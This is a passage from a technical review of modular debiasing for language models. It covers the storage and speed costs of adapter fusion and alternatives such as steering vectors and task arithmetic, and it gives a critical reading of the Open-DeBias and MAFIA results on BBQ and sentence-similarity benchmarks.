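| One adapter, no fusion | 894,528 | 0 | 894,528 |

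Going from five adapters to three removes 1.8 million parameters, or about 7% of those added. Going from five to one removes about 97%, nearly all of it because the model no longer needs fusion. A developer who mainly wants to save storage therefore gains little by dropping only one or two of five adapters.

The proportions are similar in larger models such as those in Open-DeBias. For a model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the same calculation gives about 76 million fusion parameters. An adapter with a reduction factor of 16 would have about 3.2 million, assuming one adapter per layer. Using three adapters instead of five would again save about 7%.

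Storage depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of adapters. *I2I*, a 2023 study of models that learn a series of tasks, estimates that the fusion layers for one task add 20% to 40% of the original model's parameters. In that study, the fusion layers for five tasks contain more parameters than ViLT, the text-and-image model they extend.

The same problem would affect MAFIA's example of a company whose product teams share one base model. If ten teams used BERT-base for ten different tasks, they could share the debiasing adapters, but each team would need its own fusion layers, which would add up to about 213 million parameters across the ten teams. Sharing three debiasing adapters instead of five would reduce the total by less than 1%.

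A model runs faster with fewer adapters. In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) compared how fast BERT-base processes text with different numbers of fused adapters against a fully retrained BERT-base without adapters. With a single adapter of the kind MAFIA uses, BERT-base ran at about 95% of the retrained model's speed. With fused adapters, it ran at 64% of that speed with two, 38% with eight and 24% with sixteen.

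With two fused adapters, the model runs at 64% of its plain speed, so it takes about 1.56 times as long. With eight, it runs at 38% and takes 2.63 times as long. Each adapter after the second therefore adds about 0.18 times the plain model's running time. At that rate, five adapters would take about 2.1 times as long as the plain model and three about 1.7 times, so using three instead of five would save roughly 17% of the running time. Using one adapter without fusion instead of two fused adapters saves about a third.

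These figures come from batches of 32 texts, on graphics processors that were already several years old and with software that ran the adapters one after another. Rücklé and colleagues also tried running the adapters in parallel, which was often faster for one short text at a time but slower for large batches with three or more adapters. A current system could give different results, so the estimate of 17% is only a rough guide.

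Developers can also save time by removing fusion from some transformer layers. With four fused adapters, removing fusion from each layer increased speed by about 4%. On RTE, a model without fusion in its first five layers still did better than one with a single adapter. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, removing fusion from even the first layer noticeably lowered performance. No comparable test of debiasing shows which layers matter most.

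### Removing an adapter or retraining without it

A developer can go from five adapters to three by removing two from the trained combination and leaving everything else unchanged, or by training a new fusion layer with only three adapters. These methods can have different effects, so a result for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

In the numerical example, suppose the developer removes the religion adapter after training. The softmax then divides all the weight between the other two adapters. Their scores stay the same, so the gender adapter's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.731 and the race adapter's from 0.245 to 0.269. The output changes from (2.21, 1.15) to about (2.23, 1.27). Removing the religion correction strengthens the gender and race corrections, although neither adapter has changed. Later parts of the model therefore receive different vectors from those they received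 in training.

Retraining lets Q, K and V adjust to the smaller set of adapters, but it also adds random variation between runs. If a three-adapter model does better than a four-adapter one, the omitted adapter may have caused interference in the larger model, or the three-adapter run may have gone well by chance. Training each combination several times would help separate these explanations.

AdapterDrop is the best evidence on removing adapters from a finished combination. Rücklé and colleagues trained fusion layers with eight adapters, each for a different GLUE task. In each layer, they measured every adapter's average weight on the training data and removed those with the lowest, so the remaining adapters could differ between layers. With two adapters left in each layer, the model did about as well as with eight and ran 68% faster.

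The result shows that a fused model can have many adapters it barely uses, but pruning debiasing adapters in the same way may not be safe. A religion adapter may have a low average weight because few training sentences mention religion. Removing it would hardly affect average accuracy, but it could bring back bias in the sentences the adapter was trained to handle. Testing each bias category after every removal would be safer.

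Rücklé and colleagues also tried leaving out random adapters while training the fusion layer. With eight adapters and a 75% chance of leaving out each one, training steps were 74% faster. Accuracy on RTE fell from 85.4% to 80.9%, but the score on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, rose from 88.4 to 89.3. Training this way might also prepare a fusion layer to work after some adapters are removed, though they used it only to save time.

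The two studies that vary the number of debiasing adapters differ in how clearly they describe the change. MAFIA (Jain and colleagues) describes fusing each subset of adapters on the downstream task, which implies a newly trained fusion layer for each subset. Its results therefore don't show what happens when an adapter is removed from a finished model without retraining, although MAFIA presents easy removal as an advantage.

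Rani and colleagues report results with five adapters and with three, but do not say which three they kept or whether they retrained the fusion layer. If they only removed adapters, the fusion layer had already trained on questions from all five categories. If they retrained it on the remaining three, it trained on 1,500 questions instead of 2,500, and two more categories were unseen during training. Similar scores would be much stronger evidence of generality if they retrained the layer.

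Adding an adapter to a finished fusion layer raises a similar problem. The matrices have no parameters tied to a particular adapter, so a developer could connect a sixth one without changing the layer's size. But K and V were not trained on that adapter's outputs, so the new weights may not be sensible. A team that discovers a new bias would probably need to train an adapter and then retrain the fusion layer, which is more work than just plugging the adapter in.

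### Combining modules without a fusion layer

Transferring what several adapters have learned into a single adapter avoids the extra computation that fusion requires at inference. *AdapterDistillation* (2023) does this for a platform that keeps adding tasks. It first trains an adapter on the new task's data, then trains it again with a loss that combines accuracy on the task with a term for transferring knowledge from the existing adapters. The second stage uses temporary fusion parameters, but the finished model runs only the new adapter.

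The method in *AdapterDistillation* would make the running time independent of the number of earlier adapters. It loses some modularity, because nobody can later remove one source of knowledge from the final adapter. The paper deals with ordinary tasks, so it does not show whether one adapter could hold the corrections of five debiasing adapters.

Other methods do not use adapters of this kind at all. Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) use sparse subnetworks, which store each debiasing module as a set of changes to a small share of the model's own weights. To apply two modules, a developer adds both sets of changes:

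new weights = original weights + gender changes + age changes

Most of the numbers in each set are zero, so each set takes little space to store. If a subnetwork changed 1% of BERT-base's weights, it would contain about 1.1 million changes, slightly more than the number of parameters in an adapter. The developer would also have to store their positions. Adding the changes does not slow the model down, however many subnetworks are used. But two subnetworks may change the same weight, and each is trained without accounting for the other's change.

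ConGater, a method from 2024, uses gates with adjustable strength. A gate multiplies each number in a token's vector by a value between 0 and 1, which can shrink the numbers that reveal a protected attribute. At strength 0 the gate leaves every number unchanged, and raising the strength toward 1 gradually applies the full debiasing. With a separate gate for each attribute, a user could choose full strength for gender and half strength for age without retraining.

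Gates combine by multiplication. If one gate multiplies a number by 0.8 and another by 0.5, 40% of the original number remains, so additional gates can only shrink it further. Each gate adds a module to store and run, but the model does not need a fusion layer.

Task vectors work on the whole set of weights. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after training on a task and its original weights. Developers can scale such vectors and add them to the original model:

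merged weights = original weights + λ₁ × vector 1 + … + λ_K × vector K

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, mainly on LLaMA2-7B, a Meta language model that they trained to detect hate speech. They used 6,898 short texts, each labeled with the group it concerns. They trained a separate copy of the model on the texts about each gender or racial subgroup, then merged the resulting vectors with the same coefficient λ for all of them.

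Compared with ordinary training, merging did not consistently widen the differences between groups in how often the model flags a text or makes mistakes. Results improved for some groups and were slightly worse for others. The experiments also showed that adjusting λ could make the model fairer while keeping its accuracy. The value with the best training accuracy was 0.8 for gender and 0.5 for race.

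Each of these vectors teaches the model to detect hate speech in texts about a particular group, so they are not debiasing modules. But Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues note earlier work showing that components can each meet a fairness standard but fail it when combined. This problem applies to any set of separately trained modules, so testing each debiasing adapter alone is not enough.

Steering vectors are much smaller. A steering vector is a list of numbers that developers add to a model's internal vectors while it runs:

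new internal vector = original internal vector + λ × steering vector

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight steering vectors for the chat model Mistral 7B Instruct, one for each of eight BBQ categories. For each category, they used 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, with one answer less stereotypical than the other. They subtracted the model's internal vectors for one prompt from those for the other. The steering vector is the first principal component of these differences, the direction that best captures them.

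In one BBQ question, the police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding and running a red light. Asked who was driving, the original model answered David Li. With a steering vector, it chose "Can't answer", which is correct.

On average across the eight vectors, a λ of 1.6 raised accuracy on BBQ validation questions by 13.6%, the most of any value tested, but lowered performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.8%. On separate BBQ test questions, steering improved accuracy by 12.8%, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to give fair and unbiased answers and 6.2% for fine-tuning on the same data.

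The improvement on StereoSet was only about 1%, so the vectors may mainly have led the model to choose "Can't answer" on BBQ, with little change in its underlying associations. Adding one sentence to the prompt gave more than two thirds of the vectors' benefit on BBQ, so the argument for steering depends partly on the fact that it affected MMLU less than the other methods tested.

Siddique and colleagues tuned each vector individually and averaged the results of eight separate interventions, so they did not show what happens when a developer adds all eight vectors at once. At full strength, the combined shift could be much larger than any single one, and a single vector already lowers MMLU scores. Dividing the strength by eight would avoid the larger shift, but it would weaken each correction, as averaging does in a fusion layer.

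The table compares how the costs of these methods grow with each additional module. The figures for adapters refer to BERT-base.

| Method | How modules combine | Extra storage per module | Extra running time per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters with fusion | Weighted average of outputs | About 0.9 million parameters | About 18% of the plain model's time |
| Sparse subnetworks | Sum of changes to some weights | The changes and their positions | None after merging |
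| Gates | Multiplication | One set of gates | One more set of gates to run |
| Task vectors | Weighted sum of changes to all weights | As many numbers as the model has weights | None after merging |
| Steering vectors | Sum of vectors | One vector | Almost none |

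## From five adapters to three, and to one

Rani and colleagues designed Open-DeBias to reduce bias even in categories outside its training data. A model that can do this should not need an adapter for every category. The researchers compared five adapters with three on BBQ and found little difference. They also trained a model with a single adapter. It did much worse, but it also differed from the other models in ways besides the number of adapters.

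### The five-adapter model

Most of the experiments use a version of DeBERTa-V3-Large, a successor to BERT with about 350 million parameters, already trained on the RACE reading comprehension questions. Each of the five adapters trained on 500 questions from a different BBQ category, for a total of 2,500, or about 4% of BBQ. The researchers tested the model on the remaining questions from those five categories and on all questions from the other categories.

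The model averages 98% accuracy on both ambiguous and disambiguated questions across nine BBQ categories, excluding the two that combine race with gender or socioeconomic status. On ambiguous questions, it scores lowest on religion (94%), which has its own adapter, and 100% on sexual orientation, which doesn't have one.

The paper is inconsistent about the fifth category. The main text lists age, gender identity, disability, religion and socioeconomic status, while two appendices list race in place of socioeconomic status. It is therefore unclear whether the score of 0.95 on ambiguous race questions shows success on an unseen category.

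In the trained categories, the test questions closely resemble the training questions. Most categories have 25 templates, so a random sample of 500 training questions includes about 20 from each template, and the test contains other versions of the same templates. The unseen categories have no such overlap, but the model does about as well on them, so familiar templates cannot explain most of its success.

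Results are weaker on RoBERTa-Large. With five adapters, it averages 0.92 on ambiguous questions but only 0.74 on disambiguated ones. It scores 0.64 on disambiguated age questions, even though age has an adapter. The model may have learned to answer "unknown" too often, but Rani and colleagues don't report how often it does. They also don't report how RoBERTa did on BBQ before they added the adapters, so the adapters may not be the cause of the low scores.

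### The comparison with BMBI

Rani and colleagues compare their model with BMBI, an earlier method for reducing bias in question answering. *Mitigating Bias for Question Answering Models by Tracking Bias Influence* (Ma, Kao and colleagues, 2023) bases BMBI on the idea that reading a biased example makes a model's next answer more biased.

To measure the bias in a model's answer to a training question, they put the question and answer in front of a "ruler" question, for which they know the stereotyped answer. One example asks which of two students, a girl or a boy, performs poorly in math. They also put a neutral example in front of the same ruler question, and compare the results:

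bias level = s(after the training question) − s(after the neutral example)

Here s is the probability of the stereotyped answer divided by the combined probability of the two answers that name a person, leaving out "unknown". Suppose the model gives the girl a probability of 0.30 and the boy 0.20 after the neutral example, so s is 0.60. If the training question changes these to 0.45 and 0.15, s rises to 0.75, a bias level of 0.15. Training alternates between teaching the model to answer RACE questions correctly and reducing any positive bias level.

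BMBI needs only about five pairs of ruler and neutral examples per category. Ma and colleagues took these pairs from BBQ and excluded from the test every question that shared a template with one of the examples. They also trained a separate model for each category, whereas Open-DeBias uses one model for all categories.

BMBI and Open-DeBias use very different training data. RACE contains few questions without an answer, so BMBI gives a model little practice in answering "unknown". Open-DeBias trains directly on BBQ, where "unknown" is the correct answer to about half the questions. Ma and colleagues report that DeBERTa-V3-Large averages 0.33 on ambiguous questions after RACE training alone and 0.50 with BMBI. The five-adapter model scores 0.98, 48 points higher than BMBI, but much of that difference probably comes from training on the same kind of question as the test.

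On disambiguated questions, the Open-DeBias paper reports an improvement over BMBI of nearly 6% in its abstract and 5.2% in its main text. The published scores for the nine categories average 0.98 for Open-DeBias and 0.94 for BMBI, a difference of about 4.3 points.

The comparison of bias scores contains a more serious mistake. The scores that Rani and colleagues list for DeBERTa with BMBI match those that Ma and colleagues reported for another model, UnifiedQA. For physical appearance, for example, they list a bias score of 0.48 in ambiguous contexts, but DeBERTa's score was 0.36. The accuracies listed beside these scores are DeBERTa's.

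The two papers also use different bias scores. Ma and colleagues count only wrong answers and use the model's probabilities, so a model that makes few mistakes can still get a high score. Rani and colleagues score their model with BBQ's own ambiguous score, which shrinks toward zero as accuracy rises. Rani and colleagues' claim that Open-DeBias reduces the average ambiguous bias score by 99.88% compared with BMBI therefore means very little. They also say they could not reproduce BMBI's published results.

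BMBI was not a very strong competitor. Ma and colleagues compared it with counterfactual data augmentation on the three categories that had word lists. With DeBERTa, BMBI was more accurate on ambiguous examples (50% against 45%), but the average size of the bias score was almost the same (9.97% against 10.17%).

### What changes with three adapters

An appendix to the Open-DeBias paper compares the results with three adapters to those with five. The results are listed here by their change on ambiguous questions, from the largest loss to the largest gain.

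| Category | Ambiguous, five adapters | Ambiguous, three | Disambiguated, five | Disambiguated, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Race and socioeconomic status | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gender identity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Race/ethnicity | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Disability status | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
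| Age | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Race and gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Sexual orientation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nationality | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Religion | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |

Rani and colleagues conclude that their method "does not heavily rely on a large number of specialized adapters". The averages support this, since removing two adapters lowers them by less than a point on ambiguous questions and by about a point and a half on disambiguated ones.

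When accuracy is this close to 1, however, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. The error rate on disambiguated questions rises from 2.4% to 3.8%, an increase of more than half. Accuracy on these questions falls in seven of the eleven rows and rises in only two. If using fewer adapters does reduce accuracy, it is therefore more likely to do so on questions that have an answer than on those where the model should say "unknown".

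The largest loss on ambiguous questions is in physical appearance, which falls from 0.95 to 0.90. On religion, the three-adapter model does better on ambiguous questions and worse on disambiguated ones. The table's caption lists religion among the notable gains from having five adapters, but the change it gives, from 0.99 to 0.94, is a loss. The caption's three-adapter figures for physical appearance, religion and socioeconomic status each differ by a point from those in the table.

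Changes of this size in a single category could easily be noise. In a category with 25 templates, each template accounts for about 4% of the questions, so a model that starts getting one or two templates wrong can lose five points without any broader change.

The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much its scores vary by chance. Its tests of λ, the weight on the penalty for uneven wrong answers, do show how sensitive the scores are to this training setting. With five adapters, accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance was 0.95 with λ at 0.5, 0.98 at 0.7 and 0.85 at 1.4. The difference between five adapters and three is well within that 0.13 spread.

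Rani and colleagues report the three-adapter comparison only for DeBERTa. RoBERTa would have been a better model for this test because its scores leave much more room for change.

They also give no bias scores for the three-adapter model. This matters little for ambiguous questions, where an average accuracy of 0.974 limits the average score to about 0.03 in either direction. Scores on disambiguated questions can vary more. If the model answers 93% of the religion questions correctly, its disambiguated bias score could be anywhere from −0.14, if every mistake goes against the stereotype, to 0.14, if every mistake names the stereotyped person.

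### Fewer adapters or less data

Removing adapters also reduces the amount of training data, from 2,500 questions to 1,500 if each adapter still trained on 500.

Another experiment in the same paper helps show how much this matters. Rani and colleagues kept five adapters but reduced the training data from 500 questions per category to 200. The table compares the results with those for three adapters, averaged over the same eleven rows as before.

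| Adapters | Questions per adapter | Total questions | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 500 | 2,500 | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Three | 500 (assumed) | 1,500 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Five | 200 | 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.952 |

On disambiguated questions, accuracy rises with the total amount of data. The five-adapter model with 1,000 questions does worse than the three-adapter model with 1,500. The loss from using three adapters could therefore be due entirely to the smaller amount of data rather than the number of adapters.

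The two models with less data differ in where they lose accuracy, though. On disambiguated nationality questions, both fall from 0.99 to 0.94. On disambiguated race questions, the model with 200 questions per category falls from 0.97 to 0.85, while the three-adapter model rises to 1.00. Data alone may not explain every difference, but it is hard to tell from one run of each model. A fairer comparison would give three adapters about 833 questions each, so that both models train on 2,500 in total.

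The paper's description of this experiment doesn't match its table. The text reports a mean accuracy of 82.4% with 200 questions per category, and an improvement of 3.7% overall and 5.2% for religion with 500. In the table, the scores average about 96% with 200 questions and 98% with 500, a difference of about 1.4 points. Religion stays at 94% on ambiguous questions and rises by one point on disambiguated ones. If anything, these smaller differences strengthen the paper's conclusion that 200 questions per category are nearly enough.

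### Does it matter which categories have adapters?

Rani and colleagues also trained models with three different sets of five adapters. All three include gender identity:

- The first set adds age, race, religion and disability, and its scores are identical to those of the main model.
- The second adds nationality, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.
- The third adds nationality, physical appearance, age and religion.

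Over BBQ's nine categories, the sets average 0.977, 0.993 and 0.976 on ambiguous questions, and between 0.979 and 0.983 on disambiguated ones. On ambiguous questions, changing which five categories have adapters affects the average more than going from five adapters to three.

Having an adapter for a particular category makes hardly any difference to accuracy on that category. Across the three sets, average accuracy on ambiguous questions is 0.981 for categories with their own adapter and 0.983 for those without. On disambiguated questions, the averages are 0.984 and 0.978. These figures follow the appendix, which lists race as the fifth category in the first set, but they change by less than a percentage point if that category was socioeconomic status instead.

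This is better evidence for a small set of adapters than the three-adapter experiment is, because the number of adapters and the amount of data stay the same. It also suggests that the adapters mostly learn something that applies to every category, such as when to answer "unknown".

The results for religion may also indicate which adapters the three-adapter model left out.

| Model | Has a religion adapter | Ambiguous religion questions | Disambiguated religion questions |
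|---|---|---|---|
| First set of five | Yes | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Second set of five | No | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Third set of five | Yes | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Three adapters | Not stated | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Both models with a religion adapter do better on disambiguated questions and worse on ambiguous ones. The adapter may make the model more likely to name a person, which helps only when the context supplies the answer. The three-adapter model closely resembles the one without a religion adapter, so the researchers may have removed the religion adapter. This is only a guess, since the differences are small enough to come from one or two templates.

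Another table in the paper gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores from these experiments for each category, but it does not match the individual results. For disambiguated questions about sexual orientation, for example, the three sets score 0.99, 1.00 and 0.98, but the table gives a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

The most likely explanation is that the summary mistakenly includes results from the Korean experiment, which used a different model, XLM-RoBERTa. Combining the Korean score for the same category, 0.68, with 0.99 and 1.00 gives exactly the mean and standard deviation in the summary. The other large discrepancies fit the same pattern. The summary's column for DeBERTa without debiasing is also identical to the column for XLM-RoBERTa without debiasing on the Korean questions.

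Open-DeBias's individual results vary much less than this erroneous summary suggests, which supports the paper's claim that the choice of categories hardly matters. But the paper's many inconsistencies make it harder to trust differences of a few points anywhere in it.

Rani and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The official record lists no correction or revision, and its abstract still gives the improvements over BMBI as nearly 48% and 6%.

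### One adapter without fusion

Rani and colleagues also trained a model with only an age adapter and no fusion layer. The table compares its average scores over BBQ's nine categories with those of other versions of DeBERTa-V3-Large. The scores for the model without adapters come from Ma and colleagues, who trained it separately, so small differences from that row mean little.

| Model | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
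|---|---|---|
| No adapters, RACE training only | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| One adapter (age), no fusion | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Three adapters with fusion | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Five adapters with fusion | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Whole model retrained on BBQ questions | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Although the single adapter ranks low, it is still useful, raising ambiguous accuracy by about 22 points over the model without adapters. On the eight categories other than age, the average rises from 0.33 to 0.53, so most of the benefit carries over to categories it was not trained on. With 500 questions about age, it also does slightly better than BMBI on ambiguous questions.

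Missing categories don't seem to fully explain the drop from 0.97 with three adapters to 0.55 with one. If they did, the age adapter alone should do nearly as well on age as the five-adapter model, but it gets only 0.71 on ambiguous age questions, compared with 1.00 for the five-adapter model. The age adapter also gets 0.71 on gender identity, a category it wasn't trained on. The age results therefore don't support the idea that a model needs adapters for at least two or three categories.

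Much of the difference could come from the lack of a fusion layer, which has far more parameters than one adapter and gets much more training. Rani and colleagues trained both adapters and fusion layers for five passes through the data, so the age adapter trained on 2,500 questions, counting repeats. In the five-adapter model, the fusion layer trained on another 12,500, including the age questions. The age adapter may not have had enough training.

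The paper also reports inconsistent scores for a single adapter trained on age. One table gives 0.52 on ambiguous religion questions and 0.86 on disambiguated ones, while another, in an appendix on statistical significance, gives 0.44 and 0.98. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The scores for age are almost the same in both tables, so the comparison on age is more reliable.

The last row of the table shows a baseline that Rani and colleagues trained by retraining the whole model, without adapters, on questions from the same five categories. It scores about as well as random guessing among three answers, even on disambiguated questions, where the original model without adapters scores 0.94. Retraining should not destroy a skill that the training questions require, so the training probably failed, perhaps because of poorly chosen settings. This result is therefore not evidence that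 adapters work better than retraining a whole model.

The bias scores for this baseline suggest another error. Random guessing should give a score of about zero, but the published scores average −0.22 on ambiguous questions and −0.33 on disambiguated ones. Guessing would produce these values if the calculation wrongly included "unknown" answers in the total. One third of all answers would then count as biased, giving a score of 2 × (1/3) − 1 = −0.33 on disambiguated questions. Multiplying this by the error rate of 2/3 gives −0.22 on ambiguous questions.

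The paper's significance tests compare the five-adapter model only with this failed baseline and the age adapter, not with the three-adapter model.

Other models would show more clearly why one adapter does so much worse than three. A single age adapter with its own fusion layer, trained on age questions alone, would show how much the extra parameters and training help. Training it instead on 2,500 questions from all five categories would show the effect of more varied data. A fusion layer trained over five untrained adapters would be a more direct test. If that model also scored about 0.98, the improvement would come almost entirely from the fusion layer, and the number of debiasing adapters would hardly matter on BBQ.

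## All fifteen combinations of four adapters, and how biases interact

MAFIA has adapters for gender, race, religion and profession, which can be used singly, in six pairs, in four triples or all together. Jain and colleagues tested all fifteen combinations on the sentence similarity task, using BERT and multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in about 100 languages. Performance did not improve steadily as the number of adapters grew. Some pairs did about as well as all four adapters, while others did worse than a model with no debiasing.

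### Scores for every combination

Every model has a trained task adapter, but only those with two or more debiasing adapters have a fusion layer.

The table gives each model's useful fairness, which combines its accuracy on the task with its gap. The gap is the average difference between the model's ratings for different groups, and it covers gender, race and religion. Jain and colleagues left out profession because its test sentences overlapped with those for gender.

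| Debiasing adapters | BERT: useful fairness | BERT: gap | Multilingual BERT: useful fairness | Multilingual BERT: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Gender | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Religion | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Profession | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Gender, race | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gender, religion | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
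| Gender, profession | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Race, religion | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Race, profession | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Religion, profession | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Gender, race, religion | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Gender, race, profession | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Gender, religion, profession | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Race, religion, profession | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
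| All four | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

On BERT, all four adapters together have the highest useful fairness, but two pairs come within 0.01 of it. On multilingual BERT, gender and profession together score highest (0.73), slightly ahead of all four (0.71). Race and religion together score 0.50, well below the 0.66 the model scores without debiasing.

Jain and colleagues conclude that a model may not need every available adapter to be both accurate and fair. On multilingual BERT, the gender and profession adapters together have only the best combined score, though the paper describes them as the best set for both accuracy and bias. Gender and race together are more accurate, and the gender adapter alone has a smaller gap.

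The next table averages the results by number of adapters. Correlation here means the correlation with human similarity ratings.

| Number of adapters | BERT: correlation | BERT: gap | BERT: useful fairness | Multilingual BERT: correlation | Multilingual BERT: gap | Multilingual BERT: useful fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| One | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
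| Two | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Three | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Four | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The largest improvement comes between one adapter and two, which is also where the fusion layer first appears. Comparisons among models with two or more adapters are fairer because their fusion layers are all the same size.

Adding a third adapter to a pair does not help on average. On each model, six of the twelve ways to do so lower useful fairness. On BERT, for example, adding religion to race and profession lowers it from 0.76 to 0.67.

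Using four adapters instead of three helps on average, but only one set has four adapters, so its score may reflect that particular training run more than the number of adapters. On multilingual BERT, one set of three scores slightly higher than the full set, and another scores the same.

A developer could not safely choose a small set of adapters on one model and reuse it on another, because a set that works well on one may not work well on the other. The set combining race and religion is above average among the eleven fused sets on BERT but the worst of them on multilingual BERT. Across these sets, the correlation between useful fairness on the two models is only about 0.35.

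### Better ratings, larger gaps

On BERT, every fused set is more accurate than the model without debiasing, but seven of the eleven have a larger gap between groups. Fusing the gender and race adapters gives the highest correlation of all, 0.86 compared with 0.78 without debiasing, but also widens the gap from 0.11 to 0.18. Useful fairness, the combined score, still rises slightly from 0.69 to 0.70, so a model can score better while treating groups less equally.

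On multilingual BERT, fusion barely changes accuracy. Only two of the eleven fused sets have a higher correlation than the model without debiasing, and five have a larger gap. Fusing the race and religion adapters gives a gap of 0.38, more than twice the original 0.18.

Among models with a fusion layer, rank depends mostly on the gap. On BERT, the fused sets' correlations range only from 0.81 to 0.86, while their gaps range from 0.07 to 0.22. A developer choosing among these sets can therefore largely ignore accuracy and compare the gaps.

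The gaps for individual categories show whether each adapter helps with the bias it was trained to reduce. The table compares the fused sets that include a category's adapter with those that do not.

| Category | BERT: gap with its adapter | BERT: gap without it | Multilingual BERT: gap with its adapter | Multilingual BERT: gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
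| Race | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Religion | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Including a category's own adapter makes little consistent difference to that category's bias gap. On both models, sets with the religion adapter have larger religion gaps than sets without it. The gender comparison is less clear, because the profession adapter is largely a second gender adapter and most sets without the gender adapter include it. But the one fused set with neither adapter, race plus religion, has a gender gap of 0.13 on BERT, compared with 0.18 without debiasing.

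The gender and race gaps also tend to rise and fall together across the eleven fused sets, with a correlation of about 0.82 on BERT and 0.89 on multilingual BERT. If each adapter mainly corrected its own category, the gaps should depend on which adapters a set includes. The correlation suggests that the models differ in something more general, such as how much any change of wording shifts their ratings.

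This could also explain why the gender and profession adapters work so well together on multilingual BERT. They cover nearly the same bias, yet combining them reduces the race gap from 0.20 to 0.08 and the religion gap from 0.22 to 0.05.

### Why single adapters did so badly

With a single debiasing adapter and no fusion layer, BERT's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.78 to between 0.45 and 0.66. To find out why, Jain and colleagues compared several models' ratings of 1,000 sentence pairs. The single-adapter models gave similar ratings to almost every pair.

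Their handcrafted examples show the problem. The last row compares two sentences with similar meanings, while the two rows above it compare unrelated sentences.

| Sentences compared | BERT | Gender adapter | Race adapter | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man flying a plane; a train crash | 1.25 | 3.16 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| A woman flying a plane; a train crash | 1.79 | 3.19 | 1.57 | 1.45 |
| Two descriptions of a flight from New York to Los Angeles | 4.09 | 3.50 | 2.51 | 4.19 |

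The gender adapter reduces the difference between the man and the woman from 0.54 to 0.03. But with this adapter, the model also rates an unrelated pair at 3.16 and a near-paraphrase at only 3.50. It looks fair because it hardly distinguishes between any sentences. With all four adapters, the difference is 0.10, and the model still distinguishes related sentences from unrelated ones.

A narrow range of ratings does not by itself lower the correlation, however. Suppose a developer moved every rating halfway toward the average:

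new rating = average + 0.5 × (old rating − average)

Halving the scale of a model's ratings would halve every gap but leave the correlation with human ratings unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale. For BERT without debiasing, useful fairness would rise from 0.69 to 0.78 × (1 − 0.055) ≈ 0.74, although the model had learned nothing new. Dividing the gap by the spread of a model's ratings would prevent this.

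The low correlations therefore mean that the single-adapter models also put many sentence pairs in the wrong order. On BERT, three of these four models have average gaps no smaller than the original model's, even though their ratings span a narrower range. Their differences between groups have probably grown relative to that range.

Jain and colleagues link the poor results to the adapters' loss of language modeling ability. The published scores do not fit this explanation well. The gender adapter reportedly lost by far the most ability (the figure may be an error), yet its correlation is the best of the four. The race adapter lost much less, but its correlation is only 0.46.

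Too little training is another possible explanation. The similarity task has about 5,700 training examples, and Jain and colleagues went through them ten times in batches of 512. That is roughly 120 updates, at a learning rate that is low for adapters. A model that has barely started to learn a rating task often gives nearly the same rating to everything.

The results without debiasing also suggest that training was short. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BERT normally reaches a correlation of about 0.88 on this task when developers retrain the whole model. This is a rank correlation, but the choice of measure would not usually explain a difference of 0.10. RoBERTa, which is usually better than BERT at such tasks, got only 0.39 with a task adapter in the MAFIA experiments.

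If training was too short, the fusion layer may have helped only because it added 21 million trainable parameters. In that case, the increase in average useful fairness from 0.45 with one adapter to 0.71 with two would be weak evidence that a model needs a second debiasing adapter.

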